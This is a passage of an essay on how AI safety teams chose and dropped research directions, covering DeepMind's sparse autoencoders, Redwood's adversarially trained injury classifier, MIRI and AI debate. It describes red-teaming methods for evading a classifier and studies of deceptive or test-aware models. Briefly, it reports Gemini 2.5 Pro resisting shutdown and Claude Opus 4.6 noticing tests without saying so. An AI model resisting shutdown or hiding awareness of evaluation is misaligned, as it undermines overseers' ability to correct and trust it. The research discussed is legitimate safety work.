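Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious problems, they should already make something new possible. They looked for an objectively measurable task that other people cared about and that might suit the tool. They chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds of request absent from the detector's training data.

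Their baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. They compared it with a sparse probe, which can use only a few of the autoencoder's latents (1 to 50 in these experiments). The team predicted that the linear probe would pick up accidental cues in the training data, and that a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would generalise better to unfamiliar data.

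The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets. Some were harmful requests disguised in ways that the training data did not include, and others only looked harmful, such as a request to put an alarming text into capital letters.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. Sparse probes with a single latent could not fit the training examples. Sparse probes with about 20 latents could, and they also handled new examples of the same kinds, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data. The gap was generally small for probes with five or more latents, but the team had predicted that sparse probes would do better than the linear probe.

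A further experiment showed that a shortage of latents was not the only problem. The researchers trained a linear probe on x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction, so that it could draw on every latent at once. The table gives the linear probe's score on the original activations and how much lower the score was on the reconstruction. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

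| Requests | Score on the original activations | Loss with the original autoencoder | Loss with an autoencoder finetuned on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New examples of the same kinds | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar examples | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

On unfamiliar data, the probe on the original activations put about one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 20 with the original autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that the task needed, and no choice of latents could recover it.

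### Was the training data to blame?

The team could easily have blamed the disappointing result on its autoencoders' training data. Its public collection, Gemma Scope, was trained on ordinary web-style text formatted to look like user prompts, and never on the model's own replies in a chat. The autoencoders might therefore have lacked features for the concepts that matter in conversations.

To find out, the researchers trained new autoencoders entirely on chat data and finetuned the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped by about the same amount, but finetuning closed only about half of the gap between the sparse probes and the linear probes. They then tried resetting some latents before finetuning, in case all of them already represented other concepts, and adding the probes' training prompts to the autoencoder's data. Neither made a significant difference, although they suspect that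 their setup may have been too noisy to reveal a small one.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders in another way. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, the researchers noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers removed this and similar cues before the final tests, which also kept the linear probe from learning them. They might have found the cues without an autoencoder, since other researchers found them by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

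None of this explained why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case sparse probes would do poorly even with a perfect autoencoder. The autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training could fix. Or they may have represented misleading cues just as well as the real signal. Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these explanations were true.

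Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the experiment tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on few concepts, and doubted that it tested autoencoders at all. He argued that even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than a linear probe. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they had become less sure whether probes using even an ideal autoencoder should do better.

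The autoencoder also could not beat the baseline, because the linear probe had already scored 0.999. The team had said in advance that coming close in a different way would be encouraging, so the test could have provided some evidence for the method, but it could provide much stronger evidence against it.

### From several failures to one decision

Smith and colleagues called their probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They changed course because other groups' results were also disappointing. Kantamneni and colleagues had found that sparse probes rarely beat linear ones across a wide variety of datasets, and did so mainly when many labels were wrong or possibly when data were scarce. Farrell and colleagues had obtained poor results on unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model), as had Wu and colleagues on steering. Apollo Research, an AI safety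 organisation, had found that linear probes beat sparse ones at detecting deception.

An invented calculation shows how several weak results can justify a decision that one alone cannot. Suppose a team gives sparse autoencoders a 50% chance of being a major advance. It thinks a major advance would match or beat simple methods on 40% of tasks like these, and anything less would do so on 10%. One failure lowers the team's estimate from 50% to 40%. Four independent failures, such as the team's own and those of the Kantamneni, Farrell and Wu groups, lower it to 16%.

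The real failures were not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and both projects tested probes. If the two count as one failure, the figure in the example is 23% instead of 16%. A fall to 23% is still large, and the work on unlearning and steering tested quite different uses of sparse autoencoders.

Some evidence favoured sparse autoencoders. Anthropic researchers had found that they gave a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology. Others had reported success in using them for unlearning in image generators and for suggesting hypotheses about text datasets. But the successes that included a clear comparison to a baseline were usually in narrow settings, such as recognising whether a text was a regular expression (a kind of search pattern). Nanda argued in reply to Marks that if autoencoders were as good as people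 had hoped, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

This argument depends on how well people had searched. Marks thought that interpretability researchers had chosen tasks poorly, often picking ones where looking inside the model was unlikely to help. He cared most about problems where nobody can collect data that separate a good mechanism from a bad one. He and his colleagues had used an autoencoder to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without using any gender labels. But somebody later found that just deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

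Marks also argued that some of the negative results had broader implications than the team had drawn. A linear probe used only as a classifier gives no understanding of the model. If it beats an autoencoder, the result counts against interpretability as a whole for that task, so switching to another interpretability method would be the wrong response. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the update, replied that he had indeed become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had moved mostly to other work.

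### What the team dropped and what it kept

The team stopped prioritizing what it called fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, meaning work to understand and improve the tool itself. It said this was its decision for the moment. It planned instead to study how further training changes a model, how reasoning models work, and what happens inside models trained to deceive.

The team kept the autoencoders as tools. Smith and colleagues still recommended them for exploring unexplained failures and finding faults in datasets, as they had done with the question marks. In their update, they encouraged other researchers to investigate why autoencoders failed on practical tasks and whether ones that needed less compute would be good enough, and discouraged work on small improvements in reconstruction scores. In December 2025 the team also announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public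 collection of autoencoders.

The team could return to sparse autoencoders for a particularly important and tractable research question, or after significant progress on the method's main defects. Smith and colleagues mentioned that a recent design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, had substantially reduced feature absorption. They did not say how much progress would be enough. A more precise condition might have been that a sparse probe perform as well as the linear probe on the same unfamiliar data, which any other group could have tested.

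### Was it a good decision?

The Google DeepMind team later judged that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024. The main one was measuring progress by reconstruction and sparsity instead of by performance on proxy tasks. The team had taken up sparse autoencoders after *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from Anthropic, to find out whether they could make any activation readable. Six months later, the team felt it had learned little about whether they could. It had shown that autoencoders still worked on the largest models, but not that they were useful for much. The team thinks it needed to try practical tasks to reach a confident conclusion.

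The team also admits to a bias towards sophisticated methods. In 2024 its members would have expected autoencoders to make it easier to steer a model away from an abstract idea such as "this is a test". When Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best method was a steering pattern they computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Given what the team knew in March 2025, cutting back was the right decision. By the rule pV > rT, it needed to show only that its members could probably achieve more elsewhere, not that sparse autoencoders were useless. Reasoning models had just raised many questions that few people had studied. The team had tested a prediction that could fail, compared the tool with a strong baseline and checked the best excuse for the tool's poor results. It also kept its tools and skills, so it could return quickly if the decision proved wrong.

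The decision came late, though. Linear probes were already a standard method, and the team could have run a first version of the test when it released Gemma Scope in August 2024, or earlier on a smaller model. A sceptic in 2021 could not have known how autoencoders would perform, although someone who had left interpretability off a list of research priorities that year said afterwards that the disappointment had been entirely foreseeable. In mid-2024, however, a two-week comparison with a linear probe might have saved the team several months.

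Smith and colleagues also suggested that the whole field had invested too much in autoencoders, but this claim has weaker support, and they called it speculation. A team can reasonably leave a research direction because it has better options, but it may still be useful for a few groups in the field to continue in case the critics have tested the wrong tasks.

### The case for full understanding

In its December document, the team announced a larger change than cutting back on one tool. It had given up its older ambition of almost completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It had found that larger autoencoders kept picking up concepts that smaller ones had missed, and it saw no sign that the remaining error would disappear. Networks also tend to compensate when researchers switch off one part, which makes it hard to tell what that part was doing. Yet partial understanding had already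 proved useful. For instance, it had revealed that models have internal signs of whether they know facts about a person or thing.

The team suspects that a network contains some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Past successes came from the clear structure. So the team now starts with a practical problem and tries the simplest methods first, including ones that never look inside the model. It regards full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might work, and wants it judged by its results on practical tasks.

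In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI interpretability researcher Leo Gao defends the older ambition of fully understanding models. Gao compares task-driven work to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives little information, and the overall picture can mislead. A debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals at once that several assumptions were wrong. Full understanding could similarly distinguish a well-behaved model from a scheming one, even if both behave identically in every test.

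Gao's other main argument is that people can't tell when a safety method will stop working on future systems if they don't know why it works now. Someone who understands the mechanism has a better chance of noticing that a new kind of model will break the method.

Gao also disputes that such work lacks feedback. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, predict its activations from that explanation alone, and put the predictions into the model in place of the real activations. If the model still performs as well, the explanation captured what mattered. This test is much stricter than a reconstruction score because the information has to pass through an explanation that a person can read. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions, so researchers measure progress with weaker ones.

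In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour in a language model involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in small models that it trains from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao expects that the techniques could be extended to existing models, and accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

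A commenter on Gao's essay thinks that it is. Answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure that might change the answer, and the network contains far too much detail for that. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, the commenter sees little difference from the task-driven approach. Another commenter replied that the difference matters once developers train against a detector, since a model may then learn to hide what the detector is meant to find, and deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

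Critics of the task-driven approach have also questioned whether today's tasks are a good guide to the right methods. For example, researchers can get secrets out of a model by writing the first few words of its answer and letting it continue. This works better than more elaborate methods on current models, but one reader of Google DeepMind's document expects it to fail on smarter models that recognise the trick. The reader would rather test methods on models deliberately trained to expect it. The team accepts narrow tests of this kind but still keeps such models out of its open-ended projects.

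Both sides agree that some researchers should pursue each approach, but they disagree about where the next researcher would do the most good. The test on harmful requests cannot settle that, because it showed only that one tool for reading a model's concepts was worse than a simple method at one task. That result is compatible with Gao's view that the field needs stricter measures and better tools.

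### Evidence from 2026

Later research has strengthened the team's case against the old scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so they could count how many an autoencoder found. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. In the more realistic version, where some directions appeared far more often than others, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four designs, including Google DeepMind's JumpReLU, recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones.

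The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%, or 99.9% when all directions were equally common. The failure therefore depends partly on the design, and a reader cannot tell from a good reconstruction score which design has failed.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared normal autoencoders on real language models with versions whose latents had to stay close to their random starting directions. The restricted versions did almost as well on how understandable the latents were (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with few latents (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, so training had a good deal of freedom. When the directions could not move at all, results were clearly worse on some measures. The researchers present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict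 on autoencoders themselves.

Other researchers have gone back to the problem that autoencoders were supposed to solve. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with its ordinary neurons as with an autoencoder's latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), part of a fellowship at Anthropic, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron, for example, appears to do two unrelated jobs if its output is ignored, but it contributes the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel.

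In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so reading a large model neuron by neuron could still take a great deal of work.

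If neurons are as readable as this suggests, much of the effort spent on autoencoders was unnecessary, which supports the decision to cut back. But full understanding would also be more feasible than Google DeepMind supposed when it gave up on that goal. The team could not have relied on these findings in March 2025. In the second part of Shone and Dunlap's work, though, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, just as latents had.

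There has been more progress on discovering problems without knowing what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the list of latents with a written description. One language model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. The researchers still train for low reconstruction error, but they also tested the method on a practical task, and it beat the baselines at finding the faults in a deliberately misaligned model.

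Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change of strategy. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, says the team has moved from its long-term plan of breaking models down into interpretable components to work that should help safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind had found its explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown in the model's written reasoning, then confirmed it by changing the prompt. Such explanations will be harder to find if written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to why models act as they do.

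## Case report: Redwood Research's early projects

Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in Berkeley, California, had to choose its first projects while still hiring its first researchers. It began AI safety research in mid-2021 with about six staff, and by the end of 2023 it had tried and dropped two research directions. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, from January 2026, two of its leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, discussed this history and what they regret about it.

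### A story generator that never hurts anyone

Redwood's first project was about rare but disastrous failures. An AI system that behaves well on average might still do something catastrophic one time in a million, and its developers might never see that case during training. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on Redwood's board, proposed practising on a harmless version of the problem, in which a language model would continue snippets of fan fiction without ever describing an injury.

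*Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) set out the plan about seven weeks after work began. A generator model adds a sentence to three sentences of a story, and a classifier model estimates the chance that the new sentence involves an injury. If the chance is above a threshold, the generator tries again. The team wanted readers to like the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. It also planned to train a single model later, one that would need no filter.

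The reliability target was vague. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99.99% is four nines. Shlegeris was unsure how many the project needed and suggested "enough nines that we had to do something novel and interesting to get there". Christiano had in mind something like 10 to 30 nines. Nobody could confirm such a figure by sampling, since even ten nines would require about 30 billion labelled continuations without a single failure. The team planned to offer the public a bounty for new failures once it knew of none itself. The plan included no result or date at which the team would stop.

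Daniel Ziegler, whom Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, interviewed about the work, had come from OpenAI's alignment team and led the project. The method was adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and then training it on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, began with a classifier trained on 166,210 snippets that contractors had labelled. They then ran three rounds of attacks, retraining the classifier on the results:

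1. Contractors wrote snippets that described an injury but that the classifier scored as safe.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept the versions that the classifier still missed.
3. Contractors wrote more snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
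|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Preference for filtered stories (50% means no loss of quality) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

After the training, people needed about twice as long to find a failure, roughly 44 minutes (95% confidence interval 31 to 67). A contractor could still usually break the final classifier within about an hour. The training made no measurable difference on ordinary snippets, but two missed injuries were too few to detect even a halving of the failure rate.

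Most of the reliability came from a strict threshold. The team rejected any continuation that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. This blocked a quarter of harmless snippets, but the generator could produce another, so readers noticed almost no loss of quality. With this threshold, the original classifier already missed only two injuries in a test of 100,033 snippets, a reliability of about 99.99%.

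### The team's own verdict

Ziegler and colleagues presented the paper at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, so by academic standards the project succeeded. But the team wrote in September 2022 that the project had fallen well short of its original goal, and that their announcement of the results in May had been too positive. Shlegeris now says Redwood felt pressure to look strong and competent because it was competing with Anthropic for staff.

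After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the team's tool to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. Finding it took about 40 minutes. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, which was low enough to pass.

The team also found that the classifier had learned very little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out examples from the third round as harmless, although most of them described injuries. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and its training data included only about 6,000 adversarial examples written by people.

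The contractors' instructions contributed to this failure. The team had asked for snippets with the lowest possible score that still counted as injurious, so contractors wrote borderline cases, such as a remark implying that someone had died earlier. The classifier therefore never trained on anything like the exploding eyes. The team had also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, so they could repeat the same few tricks. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise those tricks, in which case the longer search times overstate its robustness. If the team ran the project again, it would reward contractors for finding the worst failures and retrain the classifier after each of many small batches.

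A more basic problem was that the task did not match Redwood's concern, which was capable systems that understand what they are doing and cause harm deliberately. The injury classifier could fail just because it misread a sentence. A larger model would have made fewer of these mistakes, but that would have taught the team little about how to stop a system that intends harm.

The team proposed counting only vividly described injuries as failures and testing the generator without a filter. A weak model would then almost never fail, because it could describe an injury vividly only by luck. Any model that failed would have learned enough about injuries to be able to avoid them.

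The team thought its own choices might explain the failure, so it did not treat the result as evidence that adversarial training cannot work. When a reader asked why it didn't fix those choices and continue, Ziegler replied that this would mean almost starting again, and that the team could learn faster on simpler tasks. The team moved to tasks where a program could check for failures. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised on this follow-up, says the team stopped after several months with less progress than it wanted, and that it should have been able to decide to stop after one or two.

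### Interpretability and causal scrubbing

In late 2021, before the outcome of the injury project was clear, Redwood's leaders assigned some of the staff to a second research direction, interpretability. They thought the injury project had gone fairly well, a judgement Shlegeris now calls premature. Anthropic had shared promising unpublished work on interpretability, and Christiano thought the direction was reasonable. Shlegeris also believed it suited his strengths in mathematics. He now considers that a poor reason, because inventing mathematical concepts turned out not to be the most useful skill for the work.

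In one project, Redwood researchers explained how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". This 2022 explanation, which involved more than two dozen attention heads, is the one Gao's team later improved on. Redwood also developed causal scrubbing, a test of whether such explanations are any good.

Suppose somebody claims that one part of a model records only whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers run the model on a sentence about "the dogs" and replace that part's activity with its activity on a sentence about "my cousins". Both subjects are plural, so if the claim is right, the model should predict the next word as well as before. A full explanation covers every part of the model that matters, and researchers test it by making all the permitted replacements at once.

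They can turn the result into a score. Let L be the model's normal prediction error, S its error after the permitted replacements, and R its error when the replacements ignore the explanation and come from random sentences. The share of the model's performance that the explanation accounts for is

(R − S) / (R − L).

If L is 2.0, R is 4.0 and S is 3.2, the explanation accounts for 40%. A convincing explanation can still score low, because it may describe a real mechanism that contributes only a small part of the model's performance.

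Redwood applied the test to explanations that researchers had already given, and the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say this shook their confidence, because they had believed some of those explanations were good.

Greenblatt reached a similar view in a different way. He tried to find out how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He studied this choice because it affected the models' accuracy a good deal, whereas he thinks other researchers tend to pick behaviours that look easy to explain. He found many small rules and corrections to them, some of which depended on details such as capital letters. He could not write them down in a form that reproduced the models' predictions, and he never published most of the work.

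In December 2022 Redwood was running a training programme in interpretability for several dozen junior researchers. During a week's break, Shlegeris asked himself whether the work deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and he grew steadily more doubtful. The scores were low, and he and Greenblatt also felt that they were not advancing the state of the art and that published papers had made the field sound more advanced than it was. They listed problems that interpretability might solve, and for nearly every one they found an easier method that did not require a human-readable explanation.

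The easier methods were the strongest reason to work on something else, and they were later a good reason for Google DeepMind's team too. The low scores were a weaker reason, because low scores on small models don't show that better explanations are impossible. Greenblatt accepts that his findings may not fully carry over to larger models.

Redwood took time to apply this lesson. In early 2023 it used elaborate methods, derived partly from causal scrubbing, to try to detect hidden triggers in models, and was slow to discover that simple baselines did better. Later that year it shifted to safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to misbehave.

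Rapid hiring had made these changes harder. Redwood had planned to double its technical staff every six months, and had about 20 people, including interns, by mid-2022. By late 2023 it had four full-time staff. Some people had held only temporary posts, but others left because they had joined to work on interpretability, and everyone who had worked on adversarial training left too. Shlegeris thinks Redwood should have worked out what it wanted to do before hiring so many people.

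### Could anyone have known?

In 2023 a group of critics writing under a pseudonym published a long assessment of Redwood, which had by then received about $21 million in grants, a third of it for running a shared office. They called the failure of the injury project "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers robust, and on one standard test the best classifier still got fewer than half of the images right after an attacker made barely visible changes. Redwood's problem was harder because its attackers could write anything they liked. The critics thought a more thorough literature review and conversations with specialists would have saved considerable time and money.

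Steinhardt replied that one could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that failed. People had advised him against many of his most successful projects because they expected those projects to fail. He agreed that a typical machine-learning researcher would have called Redwood's goal infeasible, but he didn't consider that a reason to avoid it. He thought Redwood chose a good problem but carried out the work badly. The critics answered that they objected only to attempting the problem without a new idea.

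Both arguments have a weakness. The critics made their prediction after the team had published an admission of failure, so it could not have turned out wrong. Steinhardt recalls projects that succeeded despite warnings but doesn't say how many others failed as predicted. On its own, his argument would excuse every failure. He also advised Redwood, although he criticised its work quite freely.

A fairer test uses only what people wrote before the result was known. The record of failed defences was public in 2021 and justified low odds of success. But it did not show that the project would fail, because most of it concerned images, and the critics acknowledged that some features of text might make the problem easier.

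The evidence about the task is more damaging. In September 2021 Shlegeris gave an example of a snippet that the classifier had probably misjudged because it didn't understand the sentence. He decided not to count such failures, but said he wasn't sure how to define them or whether excluding them was right. Two months later Christiano wrote that the model was making honest mistakes, whereas the real danger was a system that waits for a chance to do harm. He guessed that this and related differences made the project about half as useful, not a hundred times less. Redwood's leaders therefore knew about the flaw that the team later put at the centre of its own criticism, but underestimated how much it mattered.

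The rule pV > rT helps show how useful better information would have been. Redwood put about six people on the project for six months and about four for another three, or roughly 50 person-months. If the chance of success was 20%, the project was worth starting only if success would equal at least 250 person-months of ordinary work. If reading the literature had lowered that estimate to 5%, the threshold would have risen to 1,000. A literature review might have taken one person two weeks, so it would have been worth doing even if it had only a small chance of changing the decision.

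A pilot could have been worthwhile even at low odds of success. It might have taken two people two months to find out, on a simpler task, whether the approach would work. At a 5% chance of success, running that pilot, and then the full project only if the results were good, would have been worthwhile if success was worth at least 130 person-months of work. Redwood's work on simpler tasks, which it did after the main project, took several months. If a pilot had needed four people for six months, success would have had to be worth 530 person-months, still about half the value needed to justify the full project without a pilot. Steinhardt's view that a 5% chance is worth pursuing is therefore compatible with the critics' view that Redwood did too much work before checking.

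Steinhardt's more detailed comments support the same conclusion. Redwood had taken on two ambitious goals at once, unrestricted attacks and a definition of failure that only people could apply. It cared mainly about the attacks and had chosen the definition somewhat arbitrarily, so he thought it should have started with the simplest task that allowed unrestricted attacks. He also conceded that the critics were partly right about the literature, since the team lost a few weeks during the follow-up to what was essentially a known problem.

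Shlegeris now says that Redwood should have expected to do badly at its first paper and chosen a project of about a month, so that it could learn from a failure without losing much time. Neither he nor Greenblatt thinks the subject was hopeless. Anthropic later used trained classifiers to block dangerous requests to its chatbots, and Greenblatt thinks Redwood might have managed a version of this in 2022 or 2023. Shlegeris thinks the main difference between the two projects is that Redwood's definition of failure was artificial. One of Anthropic's researchers told him that the injury paper had not had much influence on their work.

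They are harsher about the interpretability work. Shlegeris says Redwood should basically not have done it, or should have run many simple experiments and reported whatever it found. Greenblatt blames poor instincts about when to give up and how to build a quick first version, and doubts that reading research advice would have corrected them. He also wonders whether Redwood has since overcorrected by choosing projects that are likely to produce something instead of ambitious ones that would matter a great deal if they succeeded.

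## Case reports from theoretical work: MIRI and debate

Redwood could measure how long people took to fool its classifier, but researchers who work mainly on definitions and proofs rarely have a comparable measurement. A year without a theorem may mean that the problem is hard and the team is getting closer, or that the approach will never work.

Two theoretical programmes faced this uncertainty and had different outcomes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, gave up its main research programme after almost four years. Debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, ran into a serious obstacle in 2020, and theorists have since found ways around part of it.

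### MIRI's private programme

MIRI's older work, agent foundations, tries to describe mathematically how a system can reason and pursue goals when it is part of the world it reasons about. In 2017 MIRI added a second programme, whose aims Soares (2018) set out in *2018 Update*. The team wanted a new basis for building AI, as an alternative to training neural networks, and hoped that people could understand and align the resulting systems from the start. The team also wrote software to test its intuitions.

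Soares called the purpose of all this work "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example is the question of what happens when we subtract infinity from both sides of "8 plus infinity equals infinity". The best mathematicians of 1700 were as confused about this as a ten-year-old, but students can now learn the later definitions that resolved it. An example from MIRI's own work is logical induction, a published theory of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements. A few years earlier, nobody at MIRI could write down any such theory.

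That is a usable sign of progress, because outsiders can read and check the theory. For the new programme, Soares relied mostly on signs that only insiders could see. Ideas kept leading to new lines of inquiry, and seemingly unrelated strands turned out to be connected. The work also seemed to "give out its own guideposts", so MIRI could hire good engineers as well as mathematicians who shared its unusual taste. Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to die soon.

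A programme that will never reach its goal can also produce new questions and connections for years. Soares's solution to an older agent foundations problem, which he came across while working on the new ideas, was a stronger sign because a solution can turn out to be wrong.

MIRI decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, because explaining half-formed ideas took time and an insight about alignment might help somebody build more powerful AI. Researchers also reported thinking more freely when they knew nobody would share what they said. Soares acknowledged that the policy would reduce feedback from other scientists and make it harder for donors to judge the work, but he expected it to speed up research overall.

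In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments.

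Another team could retry an idea that MIRI had carried out badly, but should avoid one with a flawed theory. Outsiders could not tell which problem MIRI's idea had, because they had not seen the technical work. For the same reason, they cannot say whether MIRI dropped a good idea too early or spent two years too long on a bad one.

### The argument from a deadline

Soares gave one reason for stopping that applies whatever the cause. He thought the field had to solve alignment before somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. A programme too slow to finish by then would not help, even if its theory were sound.

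Suppose a theory needs ten major results and a team has found one in three years. If further results arrive at random at the same average rate, the chance of finding the other nine within nine years is about 0.4%. Within 18 years it is about 15%. A team that expects to have nine years can therefore stop without knowing whether its approach is slow or will never work. The decision is harder for a team that expects to have 18. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

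The deadline also shaped MIRI's next change of direction. In 2023, after two years of looking for better plans, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities. According to its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI had become less hopeful that a technical solution would arrive in time. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about human extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

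MIRI thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. That is the right comparison under the rule pV > rT. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed about the alternatives. She wrote in a footnote to the update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that governments and laboratories lacked good technical arguments about the risk.

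The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had become "increasingly pessimistic" that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as a separately funded group.

In a discussion of MIRI's announcement, one reader asked why an organisation that wants to pause AI would stop supporting research that a pause would make time for. A MIRI staff member replied that the organisation's leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations, although he thought it was good that the work existed. The reader's question exposed a weakness in the deadline argument, since in the example with ten results, a nine-year pause would raise the chance of finishing in time from 0.4% to 15%. Whether that justifies the work depends on how likely a pause is.

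Another reader first thought the decision was bad, but came to think the team would do better in an organisation that believed in their research. A network set up for several former members received only small amounts of funding.

MIRI's new work gets quicker feedback, but that feedback is limited. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on the danger from AI became an instant bestseller, and a congressman held it up in the US Congress, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). Sales and attention show that people have heard the argument, but not that governments are closer to an agreement.

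### Debate and the flaw that nobody could find

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way to handle questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer in short statements, and a person then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The systems train by playing against each other. One wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

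Chess shows why this might work. To check the claim that White can force a win, a judge would have to consider every possible reply by Black, and every reply to each of White's answers. In a debate, the opponent plays what it thinks is Black's best reply, and the judge follows a single game. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short calculations can settle much harder questions by judging a debate than by reading one side's proof.

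Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. The dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to block them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and choose its meaning after hearing the objection. Cross-examination prevented this by making the debater commit to a meaning beforehand.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They named this the obfuscated arguments problem and could not fix it.

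A question about prime numbers shows how it works. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that it isn't prime without revealing what divides it. A dishonest debater nevertheless says that it is prime:

1. The dishonest debater splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no divisor. If all 100 claims were true, the number would be prime.
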